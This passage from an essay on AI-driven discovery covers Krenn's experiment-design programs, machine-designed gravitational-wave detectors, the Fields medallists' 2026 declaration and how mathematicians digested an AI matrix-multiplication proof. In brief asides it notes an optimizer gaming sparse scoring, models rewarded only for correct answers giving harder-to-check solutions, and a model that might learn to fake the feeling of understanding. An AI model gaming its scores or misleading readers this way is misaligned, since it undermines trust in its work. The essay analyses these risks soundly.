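*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) argues that better data would not be enough. Einstein had too few observations to generalise his starting principles from, and he couldn't have deduced those principles because they were the premises of the theory. He had to invent them, and Zahavy thinks the way language models are built prevents this kind of leap. Zahavy made this argument in January 2026, before AI solved a series of famous mathematical problems. Sendhil Mullainathan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has since called the disproof of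 the unit distance conjecture a real conceptual advance because the AI introduced new abstractions on a small scale, though he added that it drew on ideas from the existing mathematical literature. Erdős had also supplied the question in that case, whereas a model in the 1911 test would have to find its own premises.

As a test of taste, the 1911 proposal has the same weakness as stories about Dirac's equation, because it uses a theory chosen for its success. A grader who only looked for Einstein's equations would also be measuring agreement with Einstein. A better test would check a model's theory against observations, such as the orbit of Mercury and the bending of starlight, and would include choices that physicists got wrong.

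A suitable rival to general relativity is the theory of gravity that the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström published in 1913. It describes gravity with one quantity at each point in space and time, where general relativity needs ten. Nordström's theory is simpler and agrees with special relativity, but it implies that gravity doesn't bend light. Researchers could ask a model trained without information about the 1919 eclipse to compare the two theories, choose which one to work on, judge which one is more likely to be true, and name an observation that would change that judgment.

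## Machine-designed physics experiments that looked wrong to physicists

The AI models in those benchmarks had learned from human writing, so they started with some version of scientists' taste. The physicist Mario Krenn has spent more than a decade working on programs that start with almost none. They combine the parts of an experiment, calculate what each arrangement would do, and keep those that work, including some that physicists thought were mistakes.

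### How MELVIN searched

In late 2013 Krenn and his colleagues in Vienna wanted to entangle three photons. Entangled particles share a single quantum state, so their measurement results are linked. In this case all three photons would give the same value, either 0, 1 or 2. Physicists had managed this with two possible values but not with three. The team spent weeks at blackboards without finding a suitable arrangement of equipment. Krenn then wrote a program, MELVIN, which found one within hours, according to Scientific American's *AI Designs Quantum Physics Experiments beyond What Any Human Has Conceived*.

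Krenn, Malik and colleagues (2015), in *Automated Search for new Quantum Experiments*, describe the procedure:

1. MELVIN takes parts such as beam splitters, mirrors, prisms and holograms from a toolbox and places them at random in six light paths. About 10¹⁵ arrangements are possible.
2. It calculates the resulting quantum state by algebra. Each part is a replacement rule. A beam splitter, for example, replaces a photon in one path with a combination of a photon in that path and a photon in another.
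3. It compares the state with criteria that the user has set, such as a particular kind of entanglement.
4. If the state passes, MELVIN removes unnecessary parts and reports the design. It can also add the whole design to its toolbox as a new part.

In about 150 hours on a laptop, MELVIN found 51 experiments, each for a different kind of entanglement. Its second task was to move photons through repeating cycles of states. When it reused earlier designs, MELVIN found each of the four cycles in 3.5 hours or less on average, but without reuse it failed to find two of them in 250 hours.

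The criteria didn't include symmetry, and most of the designs were lopsided. In 50 of the 51, one of the four photon paths never mixed with the others. This was useful because one crystal sometimes emits two pairs of photons while the other emits none, and keeping one path separate excludes those events from the results. Other oddities had a more ordinary explanation, such as MELVIN using beam splitters to discard half the light because its toolbox had no filter.

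### Designs that Krenn thought were errors

In 2016 Krenn was puzzling over a result from the program MELVIN. He had given it two crystals, each of which could produce a pair of photons entangled in three dimensions, meaning with three possible values. He expected combining them to give at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions. One design exceeded that, and he assumed the program had a bug.

Krenn writes in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that he had expected each crystal to produce one pair. In MELVIN's design, the photons were in a superposition of having come from one crystal or another. Physicists had built simpler experiments of this kind in the early 1990s by lining up two crystals so that their photons followed exactly the same paths. The crystals' amplitudes, whose squares give the rates, then add together. If each crystal alone produces 1,000 pairs a second, both amplitudes have a size of √1,000. When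 they are in step, the total is (√1,000 + √1,000)² = 4,000 pairs a second, and when they are exactly out of step it is zero. Before MELVIN, nobody had used this effect to create complex entanglement.

A later program, PyTheus, surprised Krenn again. His student Sören Arlt used it to look for a better way to do entanglement swapping, which entangles two photons that have never met. The standard method, from 1993, starts with two entangled pairs and makes a joint measurement on one photon from each, which leaves the other two entangled. PyTheus returned a design that looked nothing like this, and Krenn was "convinced that it must be wrong", he said in Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*. But the design was simpler than the human one, because it needed neither the initial entanglement nor the joint measurement. Krenn had distrusted it because it was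 unfamiliar, and unfamiliarity is easy to confuse with inelegance.

### The gravitational-wave detectors

The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) detects ripples in space-time using laser light sent along two four-kilometre arms. Rana Adhikari, who led the team that optimised the detectors in the mid-2000s, later worked with Krenn to look for better layouts. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023; journal publication 2025), Krenn, Drori and Adhikari estimate that ten mirrors and beam splitters allow more than 100 million layouts, even before the reflectivity of each part is chosen.

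To avoid testing layouts one by one, they built a grid in which each cell contains a beam splitter surrounded by four mirrors. A mirror that lets almost all the light through is practically absent, so a program can change the layout by gradually adjusting numbers. A five-by-five grid has up to 463 of them. The program, Urania, repeatedly makes the small changes that improve the score the fastest. In simplified form, it tries to minimise

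∫ log S(f) df + penalties

Here S(f) is the detector's noise divided by its response to a gravitational wave of frequency f. Because of the logarithm, halving the noise counts the same at any frequency in the target range. The penalties rule out designs with light strong enough to damage mirrors or overwhelm the light sensors.

The search took about 1.5 million processor-hours and produced more than 50 designs that beat Voyager, a proposed upgrade to LIGO. Before comparing the designs, the team re-tuned Voyager's mirrors and lasers for each target, so any remaining advantage had to come from the new layout.

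| Target | Frequencies (Hz) | Largest predicted gain in sensitivity over re-tuned Voyager |
|---|---|---|
| Many kinds of source | 20–5,000 | 4.2 times |
| Mergers of early black holes | 10–30 | 2.2 times |
| Supernovae | 200–1,000 | 4.0 times |
| Aftermath of neutron-star mergers | 800–3,000 | 5.3 times |

The average gains are smaller, 1.6 times for supernovae and 4.1 times for neutron stars. A detector 4.1 times as sensitive can detect the same event 4.1 times as far away, so it covers about 69 times the volume of space (4.1³). Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design*, a page by Adhikari's group, gives the figure as about 50.

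Adhikari told Quanta Magazine that the first designs looked like "alien things" with "no sense of symmetry, beauty, anything". He said he would have called such a design ridiculous if a student had brought it to him. After months of work, his team found that one design sent the light round an extra three-kilometre ring before it reached the sensor. The ring probably reduced quantum noise by a method Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried. Adhikari estimates that LIGO would have been 10% to 15% more sensitive all along if its builders had known what the program found.

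### What physicists have built so far

Several of the designs for photons work in the laboratory. By 2022, MELVIN had led to a dozen new experiments, according to *Modern applications of machine learning in quantum sciences* (2022). In 2021, a team at the University of Science and Technology of China put a four-crystal version of the overlapping paths on a chip and collected data for more than 16 hours. Wang, Hou and colleagues built the PyTheus design in Nanjing and entangled photons that had no shared past (*Entangling independent particles by path identity*, 2024).

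The detectors exist only in simulation. Adhikari's group says that "no discovered topology has been built" and suggests testing the main ideas with a small prototype at Caltech. More recent research has made the search faster but still relies on simulation. *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors* (2025) trains a neural network to imitate the slow simulator and checks the best designs with the original simulator, while *ADAPT for Science* (2026) also scores its designs in a simulator.

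The predicted gains could shrink because the main comparison covers quantum noise and laser noise but not heat noise in the mirror coatings. When the team calculated the heat noise for its simplified designs, it was unacceptably high in those with very short cavities, so the team raised the minimum cavity length from 10 centimetres to 5 metres and optimised the designs again. The simulations also leave out the difficulty of keeping so many mirrors aligned.

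### Why a simulator could replace taste

Krenn, Drori and Adhikari name three conditions for this kind of search: a huge number of possible designs, a reliable and reasonably fast simulator, and a well-defined goal. The second explains why the programs could do without taste. Suppose that one random design in a million works. If a simulation takes a hundredth of a second, a program will find a working design about every three hours. If each test takes a week in the laboratory, the same search will take 19,000 years, while a physicist with enough taste to pick a working design one time in 20 will need about 20 weeks. Proof checkers give mathematicians a similarly fast and reliable test.

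Making a simulator trustworthy is harder than making it fast. Physicists have mostly checked their simulators against instruments they understand, but an automated search covers designs far from these, and flaws in the simulator or the scoring can make a bad design score well. When Urania scored detectors at fewer than 100 frequencies, it produced designs with very narrow peaks in sensitivity at exactly those frequencies. It was therefore reasonable for the team to suspect strange designs, and for Krenn to look for a bug. But he would have lost the discovery if he had discarded the design without checking the calculation.

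Human preferences also shaped the toolbox, the grid and the goals. Klimesch and Krenn write in *Computational Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* that AI-based design has "biases distinct from those of human experts", which is more accurate than saying it has none.

### Finding a principle afterwards

Once a design had passed its test, the physicists tried to understand why it worked, using the preferences they had kept out of the search. *Entanglement by Path Identity* (2016) turned MELVIN's puzzling design into a general method. Suppose there are four photon paths, a, b, c and d, and physicists count only events with one photon in each. One crystal sends a pair of photons with value 0 into a and b, and another sends such a pair into c and d. Two more crystals send pairs with value 1, one into a and c and the other into b and d. If the first two crystals fire, the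 result is 0000, and if the other two fire, it is 1111. Other combinations leave a path empty, so they don't count. When nobody can tell which crystals fired, the photons are in an entangled combination of 0000 and 1111.

The setup can be drawn as a graph in which each path is a point and each crystal is a line between two points. A physicist can then find the possible results by hand, by listing every set of lines that touches each point exactly once. Four points can be paired in three ways, so two more crystals, one joining a to d and the other joining b to c, can add the result 2222.

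Krenn's next program, THESEUS, searched among such graphs and then deleted lines until removing any more would have spoiled the result. Krenn had needed days or weeks to understand MELVIN's designs, but could understand those from THESEUS almost at once. Preferring simpler designs does little harm at this stage, because the program already has a working design and can check that each simpler version still works.

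Adhikari's team simplified the detectors in a similar way, partly by hand. Many of the designs shared an L-shaped layout with a laser at the end of each arm. In one design the two lasers need only 36 watts each, compared with 152 watts for Voyager's single laser, and the layout has one fewer quantity to control. For the neutron-star detector, the team chose a simpler design even though it halved the sensitivity.

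Newer programs look for the principle directly. In *Meta-design*, Gragera Garcés (2026) describes a language model from Arlt's team that generates classes of blueprints, each for a family of quantum states. The aim is "reusable rules" that researchers can examine and apply to new problems, according to the University of Tübingen's *AI develops easily understandable solutions for unusual experiments in quantum physics*.

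### Can an ugly experiment be a good one?

The philosopher Michael Stuart uses Krenn's work to argue that it can. Stuart's *The future won't be pretty* defines a good experiment as one that reliably identifies the effect of one thing on another, and a beautiful experiment as one that gives pleasure through qualities such as simplicity, clarity and rhythm. The physicist Aephraim Steinberg told Stuart that machine-made sequences for controlling quantum systems usually look like "a godawful mess that happens to work". In one of Steinberg's examples, a program's irregular pulse controlled atoms better in simulations than the two clean waves that physicists had designed. Nobody knew why, or how much of the irregularity they could remove.

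If one ugly experiment is good, beauty isn't necessary for a good experiment. Beauty isn't sufficient either, since a simple and clear design can still fail to isolate the cause it is meant to measure. Stuart considers two objections. The first is that beauty may motivate scientists, but in one survey only 62% said it had drawn them to science, and a robot needs no such motive. The second is that beauty may help scientists understand an experiment. Stuart accepts this but thinks they will give up some understanding for better results.

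Stuart is right that beauty is neither necessary nor sufficient, but he also claims that ugly machine-made designs tend to be better than human ones for the same purpose. The evidence for this second claim is weaker because scientists choose which problems to give machines. Steinberg points out that people tend to find elegant solutions by themselves, so they turn to machines when the remaining solutions are likely to be arcane. MELVIN is also an awkward example of ugliness, because Steinberg had called the experiment based on its idea "gorgeous", and Stuart has to separate the program's contribution from the chip that physicists built.

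In *Beauty in Experiment*, Ivanova, Ritz and colleagues describe a closer connection between beauty and quality. They interviewed 215 scientists, nearly all physicists or biologists, and discuss famous experiments that people admire because the design suits its purpose and the result matters. One is the 1958 Meselson–Stahl experiment, which tested three ideas about how DNA copies itself. Matthew Meselson and Franklin Stahl grew bacteria on heavy nitrogen, then switched them to light nitrogen. After one generation, all the DNA had an intermediate density, which ruled out the idea that the original molecule stays whole. After two generations, half was intermediate and half was light, which ruled out the idea that old and new pieces mix throughout. That left the third idea, that each new molecule keeps one old strand.

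An experiment this clear is easier to check and leaves less room for argument. But if "beautiful" partly means "well suited to its purpose and conclusive", beautiful experiments are good by definition. The interviews show what scientists admire, but they don't show whether the experiments they admire are more reliable. Even the Large Hadron Collider can be beautiful under that definition, so Stuart disagrees with Ivanova's team less than it seems.

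Stuart may also underrate how much physicists' trust in a result depends on understanding the instrument. If a detector with a baffling layout recorded an unexpected signal, physicists would have to rule out a fault, which is much harder if they don't know how the detector works.

### From designing experiments to choosing theories

More than 50 detector designs can all be good because a detector only has to work, but scientists are right to accept a theory only if it is true, and rival theories can't all be true. Designs are also tested differently from theories, because Krenn's programs score them by assuming physics that experiments have already confirmed. A simulator built on general relativity can't show that general relativity is correct, because it only predicts what a detector would record if the theory were correct.

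The lesson therefore applies best to generating ideas, and to pursuing them where a reliable test is quick. A program could propose ugly formulas as freely as MELVIN proposed ugly experiments if there were plenty of new data to test them on. In particle physics, where a test may take decades, such a program would produce a long list of theories with no quick way to narrow it down. Better instruments could help in some fields where testing is difficult. If physicists built one of Urania's neutron-star detectors and it worked as predicted, they could test theories of extremely dense matter against signals that LIGO isn't sensitive enough to detect.

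## The Fields medallists' declaration and the value of understanding

Physicists could use Krenn's strange photon experiments as soon as they worked and look for an explanation later, but many mathematicians think a proof nobody can explain fails to serve most of its purpose. Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, argued this in a declaration on 11 September 2026, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Three days earlier, OpenAI had announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

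### What the medallists argue

The medallists accept that language models can now solve major problems in many fields of mathematics. They object to AI companies treating those problems as a benchmark, because they regard solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

The medallists argue that solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign that somebody had found new ideas. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified the solution, until ideally a student could learn it from a textbook. A few of the ideas eventually became tools that everyone uses. A company can now get the solution without the rest of this process, so a solution is a weaker sign that anybody understands more than before. The medallists fear that producing true-or-false answers ever faster could "destroy fertile ground".

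They also complain that companies often rush to announce solutions before anyone has written them up properly, isolated the new methods or credited earlier work. Without mathematicians willing to develop them, ideas from AI "would never become fully alive", in the medallists' words.

The medallists want mathematicians, AI companies and society to address these issues urgently, but they make few specific requests and propose no rule about which problems companies should leave alone or how they should publish. They are not hostile to AI in general. Howlett notes in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* that Tao had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months earlier.

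More than 7,200 people had signed by 16 September, but Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, declined. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) describes a spectrum from mathematicians who solve problems in order to understand to those who want to understand in order to solve problems. He doesn't want to tell the second group, which seems to include him, that their attitude is wrong.

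Levent Doğan, a researcher at LMU Munich, criticises the medallists in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He agrees that understanding matters most, but points out that universities and journals have for decades rewarded people for how many results they produce. He thinks it would be strange to blame machines for being good at what those institutions reward.

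### Why understanding favours an inherited taste

The medallists don't mention elegance, but their argument supports giving machines a taste for it even if beauty is no evidence of truth. People have to understand a result before they can teach it or extend its methods, and they understand simple, unified arguments more easily than long, disconnected ones. A system that preferred elegant results would therefore give people more they could use. For proofs, this preference needn't lead to false beliefs, because a theorem usually has many valid proofs and the system can choose the clearest.

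De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, explain why a proof can now be valid without being clear. They distinguish a logical proof, a series of steps that a machine can check, from an intelligible proof, which lets mathematicians see what makes the theorem true. The two used to go together, because nobody could write an enormously complicated logical proof without first grasping its main ideas. AI can now produce a logical proof without an intelligible one. Insight without a complete proof also causes problems. In 1993, Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn complained that William Thurston had presented a major insight about three-dimensional spaces without complete proofs, which they thought could block other people's work.

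Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that people who don't understand a subject often can't tell which question they need answered, so correct answers help them less than they expect. Cohn also finds that AI solutions may contain important new ideas but are often cryptic, messy and full of unnecessary calculation.

Cohn's example of a proof that failed to spread is Shinichi Mochizuki's work on the abc conjecture, a problem about whole numbers. In 2018 Peter Scholze, one of the medallists who signed the declaration, and Jakob Stix reported a serious gap in the proof. This makes the example awkward, since mathematicians may have failed to follow the proof because it doesn't work. When Lean has checked a proof, anyone who struggles to follow it at least knows that the argument is valid.

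Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, who wrote the other response that Proofs and Prompts published, thinks mathematicians can manage with less understanding. He points out that they already use theorems whose proofs they have never fully understood, much as travellers use satellite navigation without any expertise in it. He is right that a theorem can be useful to people who don't understand its proof, but anyone who wants to improve a method or apply it to another problem has to know how it works. Clarity therefore matters more for proofs with reusable methods than for answers that people only need to look up.

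### Beauty as a sign of fit with the mind

Philosophers have applied a similar argument to science as a whole. Ivanova thinks the historical record can't settle whether beauty leads to truth, since each side can list cases in its favour. She proposes that aesthetic values are conditions of human understanding, because people need some simplicity and unity in a theory to understand it. She builds on Poincaré, who wrote that the harmony scientists sense in a theory satisfies their aesthetic requirements and also helps the mind.

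Angela Breitenbach draws a similar view from Immanuel Kant, who thought the pleasure of beauty comes from imagination and understanding working in harmony. On this account, a theory feels beautiful when it suits the way people think. The feeling can be a good guide to that fit even if the theory is false. Newton's law of gravity, for example, isn't exactly true, but it helps people understand why planets move as they do.

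This view can explain why mathematicians still find computer-assisted proofs ugly, an observation Ivanova cites from Montano. McAllister's theory can't, because if scientists come to admire whatever succeeds, mathematicians should admire these proofs by now. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check well over a thousand cases and proved that four colours are enough for any flat map. No reader can hold that many cases in mind, so on Ivanova's account the proof will stay ugly however reliable it is.

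However, people can feel that they understand something when they don't. The philosopher J. D. Trout argued in 2002 that this satisfying feeling often comes from overconfidence and hindsight, so it is poor evidence that an explanation is right. In the same year, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. Their ratings fell after they tried to write out how the devices work. Scientists can make the same mistake, as Kelvin's contemporaries did when mechanical models made them feel they understood electricity.

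If beauty only marks what is easy to take in, a machine trained to please its readers could learn to make its work feel beautiful without helping them understand it. Developers would do better to test what readers can do after reading a proof. People who understand it can simplify it, adapt it to a new case or find where its method stops working.

### How mathematicians digested the matrix multiplication proof

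OpenAI's proof of 2 October 2026 that matrices can be multiplied with an exponent of 9/4 is a good case for this test. According to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a catalogue of reusable methods in OpenAI's October release, the proof takes only 13 pages but is non-constructive. It shows that fast methods exist without producing one, much as you can prove that two Londoners have the same number of hairs without finding them. The proof uses Strassen's 1980s theory, which compares computing tasks using a set of abstract numerical measures.

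Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026) published an explanation, *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, 20 days later. They split the proof into five ingredients and four rules for combining them. Their version works in any number system where one can add, subtract, multiply and divide, whereas OpenAI had covered only complex numbers. They also apply the method to rectangular matrices. Multiplying an n² × n matrix by an n × n² matrix takes little more than n⁴ steps, which is close to the minimum because the answer has n⁴ entries.

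Amanov and colleagues also proved that no combination of the method's ingredients under these rules can give an exponent below 9/4. A month later, OpenAI proved that this bound holds for every method.

Shpilka followed on 27 October with his exposition, which includes an explicit algorithm. Three days later, *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) replaced the abstract argument with a step-by-step construction that uses only whole-number arithmetic.

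The first step is simple enough to try by hand. A polynomial is an expression such as 3 + 2z, which has two coefficients, 3 and 2. Suppose a program has to multiply one polynomial, A, by four others, P₁ to P₄, and all of them have two coefficients. It can do this with three multiplications instead of four, by multiplying A by these combinations:

E₁ = P₁ − zP₂, E₂ = P₂ − zP₃, E₃ = P₃ − zP₄

The program then shifts the second and third results by powers of z and adds everything up:

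AE₁ + zAE₂ + z²AE₃ = AP₁ − z³AP₄

The middle products cancel. AP₁ has no power of z above z², and z³AP₄ has none below z³, so the program can read AP₁ from the sum. Subtracting AE₁ from AP₁ leaves zAP₂, and the other products follow in the same way.

This saves nothing yet, because each E has three coefficients, so the program has to handle nine coefficients instead of eight. With more polynomials, however, a gap of zeros opens in the middle of the sum. Pass generalises a trick from OpenAI's proof to fit part of another product into that gap. As a result, c multiplications give c + 2 products, one of them incomplete. Pass repeats the construction with many variables and turns it into a method for matrices, whose exponent can come as close as one likes to

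(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

With c = 2 this equals 3, no better than the textbook method. With c = 10 it is about 2.367, just below the record of 2.371 that stood before OpenAI's results. As c grows, the ratio of the logarithms approaches 3/2, and the exponent approaches 3/2 × 3/2 = 9/4, so a reader of Pass's version can see where 9/4 comes from. The algorithm is still useless in practice, because it would be faster than existing ones only for absurdly large matrices.

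On 9 November, Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026) gave a more direct derivation in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, reviving an idea from 1990. Doğan had recently criticised the medallists, but this is the kind of work they want more of. *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (2026), also from November, gives another derivation.

These mathematicians simplified the proof, extended it and found its limits within six weeks, so they clearly understood it. But this case was unusually easy, because the proof was short, the question was famous, and experts already knew Strassen's theory. OpenAI's later proof that 9/4 is the minimum takes 111 pages, as Maier notes, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis takes millions of lines of code. Few of the other 371 papers in the October release are likely to attract so many volunteers.

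The mathematicians also had different ideas of clarity. Pass avoided Strassen's theory so that readers wouldn't need to know it, but Amanov and colleagues kept it because it makes the best combination of ingredients much easier to find. A machine aiming for one clear proof would have had to choose which readers to write for.

### Legible search or later translation

Developers could train the research system to prefer results that people can follow. Alternatively, they could let it search freely and have people, or another AI system, translate what it finds.

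A preference for legible results could make the system miss true ones. If OpenAI's model had searched only for explicit algorithms, it might never have found its non-constructive proof, and Pass would have had nothing to simplify. The system might also avoid ideas that are hard at first but worth the effort. Ivanova cites work by Margherita Arcangeli and Jérôme Dokic, who link beauty to ease of understanding and the sublime to difficulty. They think difficult experiences can reveal the limits of a theoretical framework and help scientists extend it.

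The direct evidence on this trade-off comes from much simpler mathematics. In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI found that rewarding a model only for correct answers to school problems could make its solutions harder to check. When they instead rewarded solutions that a smaller model could verify, people found the solutions easier to check too, but accuracy improved less than with rewards for correct answers alone. Checking a solution to a school problem is very different from understanding a new theorem, so the trade-off could be more or less severe in research.

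Gowers's group in Cambridge tried to make computers prove theorems by studying how people do it, and language models overtook the group without using its insights. That is a warning about the stronger idea that automated systems should reason as people do. It doesn't count against legible output, because a system could reason in its own way and still learn to present its results clearly.

Developers would also have to decide what to reward. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes that mathematicians give academic credit for "motivated explanations", which explain how anyone would think of an idea. Such an explanation may begin with a wrong idea and correct it, and it introduces a definition only once the reader knows what problem it solves. A system trained to write short, polished proofs would leave all of this out. Sanderson adds that no program will ever check motivated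 explanations the way Lean checks proofs, so a reward for clarity would have to come from people's judgments, or from a model that imitates them. The system could then learn to produce the feeling of understanding that Trout warned about.

Translating proofs after they are found avoids restricting the search, but mathematicians may not keep up. Suppose that an unrestricted search proves 100 theorems a year, 20 of them in a form people can follow, and that mathematicians have time to translate ten of the others. A search limited to proofs people can follow finds only 40. People then understand 40 new theorems a year with the limited search and 30 with the unrestricted one, although the unrestricted search proves 60 more. If mathematicians could translate 30 a year, people would understand 50 with the unrestricted search, so it would produce both more theorems and more that people understand.

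Cohn points out that mathematicians get less credit for polishing a discovery than for making it, which keeps the number of translators down. Giving translators more credit, as Sanderson suggests, would help, and so would AI systems that explain better than the ones Cohn complains about.

Where a proof checker exists, a sensible compromise is for the system to search freely, then look for clearer proofs of what it has found. As with the designs from Krenn's program THESEUS, a taste for elegance does little harm at this stage, because the checker can test each simpler version. The extra search takes computing time, and people still have to judge which version is clearer.

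Even a perfectly clear proof wouldn't address all the medallists' concerns, because people also learn by working on problems they can't solve. When Gowers was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem for cubes by studying the gaps between them. The gaps between 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 are 7, 19, 37 and 61, and the gaps between those are 12, 18 and 24, which rise by 6 each time. He didn't prove the theorem, but he understood such sequences much better when he met them again as a student. A sense of elegance can make a research system's answers easier to learn from, but reading them doesn't give students the experience of working on a problem themselves.

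In sciences without a proof checker, translating a system's theory into human terms afterwards is riskier. A simplified account of how a drug works might omit the interaction that makes the original model's predictions accurate, and only more experiments would reveal the mistake. Scientists who can follow the original reasoning might notice a mistaken assumption before running those experiments, so legible reasoning is more valuable to them, even if the system finds fewer hypotheses as a result.
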